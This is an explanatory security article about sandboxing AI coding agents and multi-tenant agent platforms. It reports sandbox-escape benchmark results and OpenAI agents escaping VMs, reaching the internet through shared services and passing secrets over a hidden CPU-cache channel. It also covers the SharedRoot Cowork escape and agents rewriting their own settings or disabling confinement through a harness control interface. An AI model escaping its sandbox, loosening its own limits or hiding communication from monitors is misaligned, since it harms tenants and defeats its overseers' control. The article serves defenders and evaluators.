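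A builder can also cut the sandbox off from a shared service. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI, who thought OpenAI's agents didn't need a connection to a package mirror because they could have asked someone outside the sandbox to put the packages in a read-only folder. This would be slow for a developer who tries ten packages in an afternoon, but many hosted jobs use the same few packages every time.

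OpenAI made several of these repairs in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company removed potentially vulnerable shared services and cut back standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds even when it doesn't need them. The work was expensive and delayed research, and a significant number of jobs were still on hold when the article appeared. Separating tenants' credentials is probably much cheaper before a platform has any tenants.

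### Does the kind of isolation matter most?

On 1 July 2026, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj gave a talk on how to build sandboxes for agents, about three weeks before the company disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. According to The Stack, he argued that microVMs were clearly better than containers or gVisor. He had earlier developed Arrakis, one of the microVM products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested.

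He made the familiar argument that an attacker has to break through more before reaching the host. He claimed only that this made escaping from a microVM substantially harder, not impossible.

The case against containers is strong, but the case against gVisor is less clear because gVisor, like a microVM, puts a second barrier in front of the host's kernel. Bhardwaj's preference for microVMs seems to depend on how hard the microVM's barrier is to break, which can't be judged by counting barriers.

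Cohen and Fogel also rate microVMs as the strongest kind of isolation, so they disagree with him mostly about priorities. They say the kind of isolation matters less than the threat it is meant to stop and the limits it actually enforces. In the worked example, they are right about the credential inside the sandbox but wrong about the one on the host.

Anthropic's experience suggests a third priority, the builder's own code. In its most consequential incident, the part that failed was a proxy it had written to enforce its egress allowlist. This is one company's record, and it is biased because attackers tend to go for the easiest part. An attacker who finds a hole in the proxy doesn't need to spend months trying to break gVisor. Even so, a builder should review its own proxy before replacing a well-tested sandbox with another one.

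The July incident supports both Bhardwaj and his critics. The agents reached the internet through a flaw in the package mirror, which a stronger sandbox around each agent wouldn't have fixed. Agents later used a kernel flaw to escape from a container to its host, which microVMs are designed to prevent. That container was running the package mirror, so shared services need good isolation as much as customers' code does. OpenAI responded by requiring microVMs for all jobs in that environment and removing the mirror from it.

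### What AI models can break out of

Platform builders used to think mainly about human attackers. Human experts who can escape from a container are rare and expensive, and that alone protected many badly configured platforms. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) measures how much of that protection is left. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, in March.

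The benchmark has 18 scenarios. In each, a model can run commands inside a container and is told to escape, but not told which weakness the researchers have planted. The container runs inside a virtual machine that acts as the host. A model succeeds if it reads a secret text from a file in the virtual machine, so even a successful escape doesn't reach the researchers' real computers.

Four scenarios concern orchestration, the software that manages many containers across machines. Eight concern the container runtime and its settings, and six concern the kernel. Security experts rated the difficulty of each scenario from 1 to 5. In the original tests, each model had five attempts at each scenario and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt.

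The large models were good at exploiting configuration mistakes. They usually escaped at levels 1 and 2, which the researchers expected to take a security professional less than 30 minutes. These scenarios included containers that ran with most protections switched off, could write to host folders, or could send commands to Docker. At level 3, where a model may need to know about a particular flaw or combine several steps, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped 40% of the time. No model escaped at level 4 or 5.

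Many attempts cost about a dollar, so platform builders who leave one of the easy mistakes in place can no longer assume attackers will lack the skill or patience to find it.

Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of its attempts, compared with 49% for Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27%, well below the older GPT-5, but it gave up in 92% of the attempts it failed. Its score may reflect a tendency to give up as much as its ability, and a platform builder shouldn't count on an attacker's model giving up.

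While developing the benchmark, the researchers also found four unplanned escape routes. In two of them, the models skipped the container weakness they were supposed to exploit and logged in with default credentials left in the virtual machine. The researchers fixed this, but a commercial platform with the same oversight might discover it only after it had caused harm.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and the researchers added it to a revised version of the paper. The model solved every scenario at least once in five attempts, including those at levels 4 and 5, where the earlier result was zero. It had a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original, so some of the improvement may come from the higher limit.

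Mythos Preview still failed to escape in 14 attempts, and in all 14 the sandbox had stopped responding. Across the newer models, some of these crashes took down the whole virtual machine, usually after an attack on the kernel. On a shared platform, a crash like that could take every tenant on the host offline. In the worked example, that would interrupt 50 customers' work, even though the escape failed and the attacker read nobody's data.

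The researchers planted known weaknesses in the benchmark, and nobody was monitoring the models or trying to stop them, so the results don't show that models can escape from every container. The researchers also excluded escapes through a hypervisor, so the scores don't measure how well a microVM would contain a model. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded permissions.

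### What OpenAI found by October

OpenAI soon disclosed incidents that went beyond what the benchmark had measured. In July, its agents found and used previously unknown flaws in systems that nobody had weakened for a test. In September, another model got limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents attack copies of its own research environment.

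The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents found ways to escape from virtual machines. OpenAI had kept a few shared services for metrics, logging and authentication, and said its agents found flaws in almost all of them that gave limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Agents in separate microVMs on the same machine also exchanged test secrets through timing effects in shared hardware, without a network connection or shared file.

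These tests favoured the attackers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* explains that the agents had source code, configuration details and descriptions of possible weaknesses. In most of the communication tests, OpenAI pointed them to the hidden channel or told them how to use it. Most of the channels were slow. The timing method also needs a cooperating program at each end, so a tenant can't use it to read an unwilling neighbour's files. But it could let a hijacked agent pass its own tenant's secrets to an attacker renting space on the same machine, which a single-tenant host would prevent.

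ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI strengthened its defences and resumed training on 1 October. A smaller platform may have neither those monitors nor the money for this kind of testing, which used hundreds of billions of tokens.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the July incident showed why the company shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now puts a sandbox inside a virtual machine, cuts the whole cluster off from the internet and monitors the models. This is close to Cohen and Fogel's position, although the design keeps the virtual machine that Bhardwaj argued for.

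The harm can also spread beyond a platform's customers. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The worked example includes only tenants, so its totals could be too low if a compromised host can reach the internet.

### What would settle the dispute

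An experiment could answer much of it. Researchers could build four copies of the same platform, two with containers and two with microVMs. In each pair, one copy would use a shared credential and the other a separate credential for each tenant. The same agents would attack all four with the same budget, and the researchers would count the test tenants whose data the agents reached. If changing the credentials made more difference than changing the sandboxes, Cohen and Fogel would have the better argument. The researchers would also have to vary where the shared credential is stored, because changing its location reversed the result in the worked example.

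Incident records from commercial platforms would be even more useful if they showed which part failed first, how many tenants the attacker could reach, what stopped the attack and how many sandboxes of each kind were running. The counts matter because ten container escapes and one microVM escape wouldn't show that containers are less secure if there were a hundred times as many containers.

Until then, a builder can make a reasonable decision without choosing a side. If it runs code from strangers, it should use a microVM or a well-tested equivalent, since plain containers are hard to justify given the benchmark results. But it shouldn't wait for that migration to replace credentials that work for all tenants. Replacing them may be less work, and in the example it prevented more than four times as many exposures.

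### What a hosted service should be able to prove

A platform builder should be able to tell a customer how many tenants a failure at each layer could expose. It needs to know the largest number of tenants on one host and whether hosts can contact each other. It also needs a list of every credential that works for more than one tenant, including where each one is stored, what it opens and how quickly someone can cancel it. If nobody at the company can produce that list, it can't rule out that a failure would expose every customer's data.

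It should also have tested those numbers. A useful test starts by assuming that the sandbox has already failed. The builder creates two test tenants, gives a tester full control of a host that runs the first, and asks them to reach the second tenant's data on another host. OpenAI ran some of the tests this way during its September training pause, starting with an agent that already controlled its host. A customer can reasonably ask when the last test took place, how far the tester got and whether the builder has fixed the problems the tester found. The customer doesn't need the technical details, which could help an attacker.

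Developers can do little to inspect a hosted service, but they control what they give it. A developer who connects an agent to GitHub can usually choose a credential that opens one repository and expires soon. If the platform then leaks every tenant's credentials, that developer has only one repository exposed, and only until the credential expires. Developers can also ask what the service keeps after a session ends, because deleting the sandbox may leave copies of its output in the logs.

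A security team can ask for more, especially before signing a large contract. If the vendor offers a dedicated host, the team should ask whether the credentials, logs and package mirror are dedicated too. It should also ask how quickly the vendor patches its host kernels, since OpenAI's agents used a flaw that was already public. The most useful question may be whether anything on a machine that runs customer code can open another customer's data, which the reply "we use microVMs" doesn't answer.

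## Who decides what is mounted and how the sandbox is configured

A microVM has its own kernel, but whoever sets it up decides which host files appear inside it. Three of the nine questions concern that decision. Platform builders need to know whether tenants can influence what the platform mounts (question 2), developers need to know what the sandbox mounts by default (question 6), and security teams need to know whether the vendor, the platform team or the end user controls the configuration (question 9). Cohen and Fogel's list in question 9 is too short, because in several failures that researchers reported in 2026, the settings came from a repository or from the agent itself.

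### Seven parties who can change a sandbox

| Party | How it can weaken the sandbox | What limits the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor, which makes the product | Ships a default that shares too much with every customer | Customers inspect a new sandbox, and inspect it again after updates |
| Platform team, which runs the sandboxes | Mounts a host folder or a credential for convenience | A second person reviews changes to the standard setup |
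| Administrator, who sets an organisation's rules | Writes a rule so broad that it exposes everyone | The administrator tries each rule on a test account first |
| User | Shares a whole home folder, or turns the sandbox off to finish a job | Central limits that users can't loosen |
| Tenant | Requests a path that leads to someone else's files | The platform offers only the tenant's own storage |
| Repository | Contains settings that the agent's software obeys | The software ignores them until the user consents |
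| Agent | Edits its own settings, or contacts the program that controls its sandbox | Both stay out of reach of code in the sandbox |

The sandbox is there to contain the last three, so none of them should be able to loosen it. They may still need some influence over its configuration, because a project's authors know which packages its tests need and a tenant knows which dataset a job should read. A safe design lets them request more access, which someone else must grant, or tighten the rules themselves. For example, a repository can safely make its own records folder read-only.

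How much the user should decide depends on whose data is at risk. A developer working alone may reasonably share any folder with the sandbox, because they will bear the loss. An employee who does the same on a company laptop may be putting customer records at risk without the authority to do so.

### What a mount lets the agent do

The simplest control on a mount is its mode, which in Claude Cowork is read-only, read-write or read-write without deletion. The last would suit someone who wants an agent to update a folder of invoices without deleting any. But an agent allowed to edit a file can probably erase its contents, so the folder still needs a backup. None of the three modes prevents theft, because an agent can copy a password from any file it can read.

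Administrators can also limit which folders a sandbox may mount. For Cowork, Anthropic lets companies set a list of permitted paths, which they distribute to employees' computers through device-management software.

Symbolic links, which are small files that point to another file or folder, make the check behind such a list easy to get wrong. Suppose a company permits only a folder named Projects, which contains a link named "archive" that points to the user's home folder. If the software checks the requested path before following the link, it approves "Projects/archive", and the operating system then opens the home folder. Anthropic therefore advises developers to follow links first and then check the resulting path. The software should also open exactly the location it checked, because code that can write to Projects might change the link in between.

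On a shared platform, the same mistake could expose another tenant. If tenants can enter a folder path, the platform has to handle every link and every odd spelling correctly. It is safer to accept only dataset names, which each tenant picks from its own list, and have the platform look up the location. Tenants may also influence mounts indirectly, for example through a start-up script that the platform runs for them, so a full answer to question 2 has to cover those routes too.

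### What Docker Sandboxes share

Docker Sandboxes run coding agents in microVMs on a developer's machine. The agent has administrator rights inside the microVM, so the host's safety depends on the microVM's boundary and on what the developer shares across it. Docker offers three ways to give the agent a project.

| Mode | What the agent can do to the host's copy | Where its work goes |
|---|---|---|
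| Direct | Read and change it | Straight into the host's files |
| Clone | Read it | Into a private copy inside the microVM |
| Mountless | Nothing | Into the microVM's own file system |

According to Docker, a developer who runs the start command without naming a folder shares the current one, in direct mode unless they ask for a clone. The answer to question 6 therefore depends on which folder the developer runs the command from. Running it from the home folder would share all the developer's projects, along with any SSH keys and cloud credentials stored there. Docker's *Organization policy* confirms that, unless an administrator intervenes, a sandbox can mount any directory the user can access.

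Clone mode protects the project from bad edits, and the developer can review the agent's work before bringing it back. However, the agent can still see the repository. The developer has to choose clone mode when creating the sandbox. Docker's *Workflow patterns* explains that the developer must remove and recreate the sandbox to switch to direct mode.

Mountless mode has been available since version 0.42.0 of Docker's command-line tool. It suits a developer who wants to try an unfamiliar package or start a project from scratch. The developer copies files in and out by hand. Files inside survive a restart but disappear when the developer removes the sandbox.

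A sandbox with no mounts may still have other connections to the host. Many developers use an SSH agent (unrelated to AI agents), a background program that holds their SSH keys and signs login requests with them. If one is running, Docker forwards a connection to it into the microVM. Code in the sandbox can't copy the private key, but it can request the signatures that servers require at login. While the sandbox is running, a hijacked AI agent could probably use the key to log in to any server that the network rules let it contact. Local MCP servers are another connection. They run on the host with the host's permissions, so the microVM doesn't restrict what they do.

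Supported agents also share a store of skills, which are reusable instructions and scripts. Docker's documentation is inconsistent about whether agents can write to this store. One passage in the security overview describes it as read-only by default, another describes it as read-write unless the user opts out, and a separate Docker page describes it as read-only. With write access, an agent in one sandbox could alter a script that an agent in another later runs. Docker acknowledges that sandboxes sharing the store are inside the same trust boundary.

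A developer can check whether the sandbox can write to the store by trying to write a harmless file there from inside the sandbox. They should repeat the test in older sandboxes, because a sandbox keeps its original mounts until someone recreates it.

### The SharedRoot dispute

In its May article, Anthropic wrote that Cowork's virtual machine contained the user's chosen workspace and a settings folder, and that "nothing else on the host is visible". On 23 July, the security company Accomplish AI published a finding it called SharedRoot. According to The Hacker News, the company's researchers found that Cowork on a Mac shared the Mac's entire file system with the virtual machine in read-write mode. Only root, the administrator account inside the virtual machine, could see the shared file system.

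The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the agent ran as an ordinary user, who would have seen only the folders that Anthropic described. But if the researchers are right, the other files were also inside the virtual machine, and only a permission check kept the agent from accessing them. The kernel inside the virtual machine enforced that check, so a flaw in that kernel could let the agent bypass it.

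The researchers connected one folder to a new Cowork session and sent a short message. The agent became root through a published Linux flaw, then read and changed files across the Mac. It had the same access as the logged-in user, including to SSH keys and cloud credentials, and no permission prompt appeared.

This removed much of the benefit of using a virtual machine, because the mount made the files accessible from inside it even if the hypervisor worked perfectly.

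Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without issuing a fix. Mynavi News' *Anthropicの「Claude Cowork」、サンドボックスを突破しMacの機密情報にアクセス可能* (2026), a Japanese article, says this was because the attack depended on a flaw in Linux, not Cowork, and adopting the Linux fix would solve the problem. SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026) adds that Anthropic regarded the researchers' other suggestions as defence in depth, meaning useful extra protection rather than fixes for a vulnerability.

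Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI replied that the same part of Linux regularly produces such flaws, so a product that depends on there being none will always be "one bug behind". His company recommended sharing only the folders the user had connected, or at least making the host mount read-only.

Anthropic has a point about what started the attack, since the researchers needed the Linux flaw to become root, but the mount determined which files on the Mac they could reach. If Cowork had shared only the connected folder, the same flaw would have given the agent full control of the virtual machine but no access to other files on the Mac. SOCRadar also considers the broad mount the most consequential condition in the chain. The read-only version of the recommendation would help much less, because the agent could still read every credential.

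News reports disagree on whether Anthropic fixed the problem. The Hacker News gives Accomplish AI's estimate that about 500,000 Mac users were affected before a patch, but also reports that Anthropic issued no fix. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* describes the issue as "addressed", though without a direct fix, and TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* calls it partially mitigated.

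Linux developers fixed the kernel flaw in mid-June, according to TechRadar. A later version of Cowork also ran code on Anthropic's servers by default, which removes this route to the user's Mac. Neither change narrowed the mount, and people who chose to run Cowork locally were still exposed when the reports appeared. The kernel fix helps them only once it reaches the Linux system inside Cowork, so it is misleading to call Cowork "patched" because Linux is. On 21 July, Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, still listed several of its kernel branches as vulnerable or unfinished.

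The researchers demonstrated the attack on their own Mac and didn't establish whether it works on Windows. SOCRadar found no confirmed use by criminals. The 500,000 figure is an estimate of how many people ran local sessions, not a count of victims.

Moving Cowork to the cloud also changes who makes these decisions. The user's Mac is safer, but the user is now a tenant on Anthropic's platform and can't inspect the mounts there.

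### Other programs on the same computer

The security company Armadin had already found that a program on a Windows host could get Cowork to run commands as root inside its virtual machine. The program could also replace the egress allowlist for individual commands with one that permitted every destination, according to SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026).

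Anthropic rejected this report within four days, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026). It argued that the attacker must already be able to run code on the host. That is a fair answer about the user's files, since such code can usually read them without Cowork. It is less satisfying for a security team, because the virtual machine lets the code run where endpoint detection software can't monitor it. An allowlist that any local program can override also gives the team little central control.

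Rapid7's *CVE-2026-7574* describes a similar weakness on Macs. Before starting the virtual machine, Cowork checked that the disk image existed and had the right version label, but not whether anyone had altered its contents. Another program running as the same user could change the image, and Cowork would use the altered image at every later start. The listed fix is to upgrade Claude Desktop, the application that includes Cowork, to a version later than 1.2278.0.

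### Settings that come with a repository

Many coding agents read a settings file from the project they open, so that the agent behaves the same way for everyone on a team. In Claude Code, this file can define hooks, commands that run automatically at certain moments, such as the start of a session. A repository can therefore use a hook to run a program on the developer's computer.

Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran before the user had consented. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a repository to review someone's proposed change. Claude Code read the project's settings during start-up, so a hook in those settings ran before the trust question appeared.

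Anthropic fixed all three by waiting for the user to accept before reading or running anything from the project's configuration. More broadly, it advises treating a project's settings as if they came from the internet, as these settings did.

The repair makes the question meaningful, but the answer still depends on the user. Many people reviewing a stranger's code will click yes because they can't start work otherwise. Settings can also change after the user has accepted the folder, so developers should find out whether their tool prompts again when an update adds a hook. Pillar Security's *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* lists four recurring failures in agent sandboxes, including workspace settings that are really executable code. A safer tool would let a repository set harmless preferences, such as code formatting, but reject any project setting that runs a command or widens access.

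### Settings the agent can change

Consent doesn't help if the agent can write the settings itself. *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, April 2026) describes this problem in three command-line agents. In each, code inside the sandbox could change a file that the agent's software would read the next time it started. The software then followed the new settings outside the sandbox, with the user's full rights. The researchers work for Cymulate, which sells simulated attacks, but they give enough detail about each design for vendors to check the findings.

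In Claude Code on Linux, the sandbox made the project's settings file read-only only if the file existed when the session began. Most projects have no such file, so code in the sandbox could create one containing a hook. Anthropic fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-25725, in version 2.1.2, 16 days after receiving the report. The researchers recommended protecting the path whether or not the file exists, or making the whole settings folder read-only.

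OpenAI's Codex CLI had nearly the same gap. Its file-writing tool could create the project's configuration folder without approval if the folder didn't exist. A new configuration could switch the sandbox off at the next start. It could also leave the sandbox on and set a notification command, which Codex ran outside the sandbox, so a user who checked would have found the sandbox enabled. OpenAI closed the report as "informational", saying that prompt injection was out of scope and that configuration changes required approval. The researchers answered that prompt injection was only one way to deliver the attack and that creating the missing folder required no approval, but OpenAI didn't reply.

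The researchers have the better argument. OpenAI's second reason describes how the protection should work, but the researchers reported a case where it failed. A sandbox is also supposed to contain the model even after someone has manipulated it, so ruling out prompt injection excludes one of the main reasons for having a sandbox.

By default, Google's Gemini CLI gave its sandbox write access to the user's personal Gemini folder. That folder held settings for every project on the machine, so a change made in one would affect them all. It also held the user's Google login token, which code in the sandbox could steal without waiting for a restart. Google acknowledged the report in January but hadn't released a fix or given a decision when the researchers published on 7 April. Codex and Gemini CLI users should check that their version protects these files.

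An agent may also be able to contact the program that controls its sandbox. Callahan (2026), in *DeepSeek Harness Sandbox Escape Lets AI Agents Disable Their Own Confinement*, reports such a flaw in an open-source coding agent that appeared in August. Its sandbox restricted file access but shared the host's network, so code inside could contact the harness's control interface. The interface accepted or rejected requests based on an address the sender supplied, without checking where the connection came from. One request from inside the sandbox gave the agent full access and turned off approvals.

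OX Security tested this by running the same command in two otherwise identical sessions. The sandbox blocked the command in the first session. In the second, the agent changed its own permissions first, and the command then wrote outside the workspace. The harness recorded the permission change as the user's decision. The developers released a fix, version 0.1.2-alpha.1, three days after the disclosure, and OX Security confirmed that it worked.

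The Claude Code flaw is an earlier counterexample to Callahan's claim that this is the first confirmed vulnerability in which an agent's sandbox was the direct target. Read-only settings files would have stopped the Claude Code attack but not this one. Stopping this one would have taken a control interface that code in the sandbox couldn't contact, or one that required a secret the code couldn't read.

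The labels vendors give to vulnerability reports are a poor guide to these risks. Anthropic paid a bounty for a flaw in how Claude Code protected its settings, while OpenAI called a very similar one informational. Anthropic closed the SharedRoot report as informative, although the flaw could expose a whole Mac. A vendor may use such a label only because a report falls outside its rules for vulnerabilities. A security team should read the stated reason and decide whether the flaw would matter in its own company.

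### Who can lock the settings

Kalendarov and colleagues found that Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all load their settings in layers. The organisation's policies come first, followed by the user's settings and then the project's, though the details vary. An administrator can write a rule in the organisation's policies, but the layering doesn't guarantee that the rule takes precedence.

Administrators need the strictest setting to apply whenever settings that affect access conflict. For example, if a company's policy blocks network access and a project's settings allow it, the block should remain. Letting the most specific setting override the others is convenient for preferences such as colours, but it is dangerous for security because the project would get network access despite the company's policy.

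With Docker Sandboxes, an organisation's network policy completely replaces the developer's local rules. The local rules still appear in the tool's list, marked inactive, so a developer can see why a connection failed. Docker also lets administrators control which host paths a sandbox can mount and which MCP servers it can use. Without such policies, the developer decides which network destinations to allow. Kit authors, who write ready-made agent setups, add their own rules.

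Administrators have to close gaps in Docker's central control. According to Docker's *Organization policies*, the rules apply only to people who hold a particular licence, so a contractor without one could use the same product with no central limits. Docker also offers sign-in enforcement, which lets only members of an organisation use sandboxes on the organisation's managed machines. Without it, a company that buys the policies may control only the employees who sign in as expected.

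Locking the sandbox's configuration also affects only what runs inside the sandbox. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands and the processes they start, while the agent's file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it. On Windows, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the user works inside WSL2, which provides a Linux environment. An administrator who requires the sandbox everywhere therefore has to handle Windows laptops separately.

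A security team choosing between Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI should ask each vendor whether an administrator can force the sandbox on, restrict its mounts and block hooks defined in repositories. For each setting, the team should also ask whether a user or project can override the administrator's choice, since a general statement that the product supports enterprise policies doesn't answer that.

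Developers who have to wait for approval may work around the sandbox, so administrators should allow the usual project folders in advance and require approval only for unusual ones. They should also be careful with broad rules, because a rule that allows everything under users' home folders would protect very little, even if few developers complained about it.

### Acceptable answers and how to test them

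A platform builder should be able to say that tenants choose mounts only from their own storage and never supply a path on the host. To test this, the builder can create two test tenants and put a marker file in the first one's storage. The second tenant then tries to reach the file through every feature that affects mounts, including links and start-up scripts, and every attempt should fail.

The builder should also become root inside a sandbox and list everything mounted there. In Cowork, the same check from an ordinary account could have missed that the whole Mac was mounted. If the builder finds a hidden mount, they should remove it rather than tighten its permissions, because a single kernel flaw could still expose the files.

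For a developer, a good answer to question 6 is a short list, such as only the project folder and a package cache. The developer can check the answer by putting a marker file just outside the project folder and looking for it from inside the sandbox, with the highest rights the product allows. Some products don't let users become root in the virtual machine, and then the developer has to ask the vendor what root can see.

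Developers should also check whether the agent can change its own settings. They can ask the agent to create the tool's project settings file, containing only a harmless preference. The tool should refuse or ask for approval. The test should use a project that has no settings file yet, because a test with an existing file would have missed the flaw in Claude Code.

A security team should accept an answer to question 9 that divides control among the vendor, an administrator and users. The vendor supplies strict defaults, the administrator sets limits that no one with less authority can loosen, and users make their own choices within those limits. Collabnix's *Filesystem demo*, a training exercise for Docker Sandboxes, includes a simple test of the limits. An administrator denies access to a folder, then tries to create a sandbox that mounts it. The attempt should fail.

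That product runs the check when someone creates a sandbox, so an existing sandbox may keep a folder that the new rule forbids. The team should also test an old sandbox and recreate it if necessary. It should repeat the test from an ordinary employee's account, from an account without the policy licence, and in a repository whose settings would loosen a rule.

These tests need repeating after major updates. When Cowork began running code in the cloud by default, users who accepted the default got a different sandbox. A company that had approved Cowork because the code ran on its own laptops would need to review it again.

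## Can the agent read everything or only the project?

Many coding agents work directly on the developer's own file system, restricted by operating-system rules. Such an agent can read every file the developer can open, including secrets that nobody mounted in the sandbox, unless a rule hides it. Three of the nine questions deal with this. Developers should ask which credentials their environment holds (question 4) and whether the agent can read the whole file system (question 5), and security teams should ask whether the sandbox restricts reading or only writing (question 7).

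### How a readable secret leaves the machine

Blocking write access stops an agent from changing or deleting files, but read access is enough to steal their contents. For example, an agent investigating a failed login might print a credentials file to check it. The output goes to the model, which usually runs on the vendor's servers, so the password leaves the machine even without an attack.

Passwords the agent reads may also end up in a company's logs. Codex can export activity logs to the company's monitoring system, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists snippets of tool output among their contents. The export is off by default.

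A hijacked agent can also send a secret to an attacker if the network rules allow it. Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to limit both file and network access, because an agent with open network access could send out SSH keys, and an agent with open file access could change system files to get onto the network.

### One developer's home folder

A hypothetical developer's home folder contains a project folder, an SSH key, a file of cloud credentials, a browser profile with history and login cookies, and a shell settings file that sets an access token for a package library each time a terminal opens. The project folder includes a settings file with the password for a test database.

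The table compares three read rules. The middle one hides the SSH and cloud folders by name.

| | Reads everything | Reads everything except two named folders | Reads only the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project folder and database password | exposed | exposed | exposed |
| SSH key | exposed | hidden | hidden |
| Cloud credentials | exposed | hidden | hidden |
| Browser profile | exposed | exposed | hidden |
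| Shell settings and package token | exposed | exposed | file hidden, token probably still exposed |
| Work that breaks | none | Git over SSH, cloud commands | also tools in the home folder, other projects, personal Git settings |

An exclusion list protects only the files that someone remembered to put on it. This developer excluded the keys but forgot the browser's cookies, which may let a thief into accounts without a password. Some browsers encrypt their cookies, which helps.

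Even under the strictest rule, the agent can read two secrets. The database password is inside the project, where the agent is supposed to work. The package token is in an environment variable, which the agent inherits from the terminal that started it. Hiding the file that set the variable doesn't remove it, so the developer has to do that separately.

OpenAI's *Permissions* shows how to hide project files with a pattern that matches every file ending in ".env", a common ending for settings files that contain passwords. On Linux and Windows, Codex may need a limit on how many folders deep it looks for matches before the sandbox starts. A password file below that depth could stay readable, so the developer should check where the project keeps such files.

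Letting the agent read only the project is the strictest rule, and it also breaks the most work. Developers often install programming languages in their home folder, and an agent that can't read them can't run the tests. makandra's *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration* hides the home folder but has to reopen the folders that hold Ruby and Node. An agent in a Docker sandbox has a similar problem, because Docker doesn't pass the user's personal agent settings into the sandbox.

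Developers may blame the read rule for failures that restoring access to the home folder won't fix. In Claude Code's sandbox on a Mac, Git over SSH fails even when the key is readable and the server is allowed, because the connection can't authenticate to the sandbox's proxy. Most database programs fail on every platform because they don't use the proxy.

### What the products allow by default

These are the defaults for local use in each product's documentation, with the date of the version consulted.

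| Product | Is the sandbox on? | Reading | Writing | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (21 October 2026) | No, the user turns it on | Whole computer, except certain denied folders | Project, a temporary folder and folders the user adds | No approved sites at first; usually asks about each new one |
| Codex (June and July 2026) | Yes | Whole computer | Project and temporary folders | Off |
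| Cursor (24 November 2026) | Yes, for most shell commands in the recommended mode | Whole computer | Project and temporary folders | Built-in list of package and developer sites |
| Gemini CLI (August 2026) | No, the user turns it on | Most files on a Mac; mounted folders in a container | Project on a Mac; the mounted project in a container | Open on a Mac |

OpenAI's documentation suggests that Codex can read files outside the project by default, though it doesn't state this outright. Its example of a profile limited to the project extends the standard profile and has to deny access to the whole disk first, which would be unnecessary if the standard profile already hid other files. Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access*, based on an account by an OpenAI engineer, also says that Codex can read files across the computer but write only in the workspace.

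Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes the loosest combination, a default Mac profile that allows both broad reading and open network access. Google offers stricter profiles, including one that restricts reading and sends network traffic through a proxy, but the user has to select them. Google says the container version shares none of the user's files outside the project, but Kalendarov and colleagues also found the user's personal Gemini folder and login token in the container.

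Claude Code's network default also depends on how the developer runs it. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, which lets sandboxed commands contact any site that the developer or an administrator hasn't locked or blocked. In that mode, the sandbox limits what the agent can change but does little to stop it from sending out what it reads.

### Why Pillar's table is wrong about Claude Code

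By default, Claude Code's sandbox allows read access to the entire computer, apart from certain denied directories, according to Anthropic's documentation from October 2025. Anthropic wrote of the same sandbox in May 2026 that "reads are allowed". A table in Pillar's article of February 2026 incorrectly lists Claude Code as able to read only the current directory; the default did not change between February and May.

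The mistake probably came from Anthropic's announcement, which Cohen and Fogel cite. Anthropic wrote there that the sandbox allows read and write access to the current directory. A reader could easily conclude that the agent can't read anything else, when only writing is limited to the project.

Another Claude Code protection might have added to the confusion. In manual mode, the user has to approve any read by the agent's file tools outside the folder where the session started. Anthropic describes this as a permission prompt, so it doesn't restrict a shell command the user has approved.

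A security team that relied on Pillar's table would have answered question 7 wrongly for Claude Code. Cohen and Fogel's question is still a good one, but their error shows why a team should run its own tests to answer it.

### What Cursor changed after November 2025

Cohen and Fogel list a credential exposure in Cursor, citing Luca Becker's post "When Sandboxing Leaks Your Secrets" (4 November 2025). Cursor's sandbox limited writing to the workspace but let the agent read the full file system, including credential files. The agent could read those files without escaping the sandbox, which was working as designed.

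An agent can read files outside the project even when no attacker is involved. In *Cursor agents should be restricted from access of files outside the project*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user describes asking the agent to fix compilation errors. The agent searched the project and then the user's home folder. The user noticed only because the Mac began showing permission prompts for personal folders. This is a single report, but the default settings allow that behaviour.

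Cursor added a stricter option on 1 October 2026, about eleven months after Becker's post. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a Read Access setting with two values. "System", still the default, lets the agent read outside the workspace without asking. "Workspace" makes the agent's file tool ask first, keeps searches inside the workspace, and hides most of the computer from sandboxed commands on Macs and Linux. Those commands can still read system libraries, programming tools and certificates, so most builds should work.

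The difference is clearest with SSH keys. According to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*, sandboxed commands can always read the SSH folder in System mode. In Workspace mode, they can read only the folder's list of known servers, which contains no private keys.

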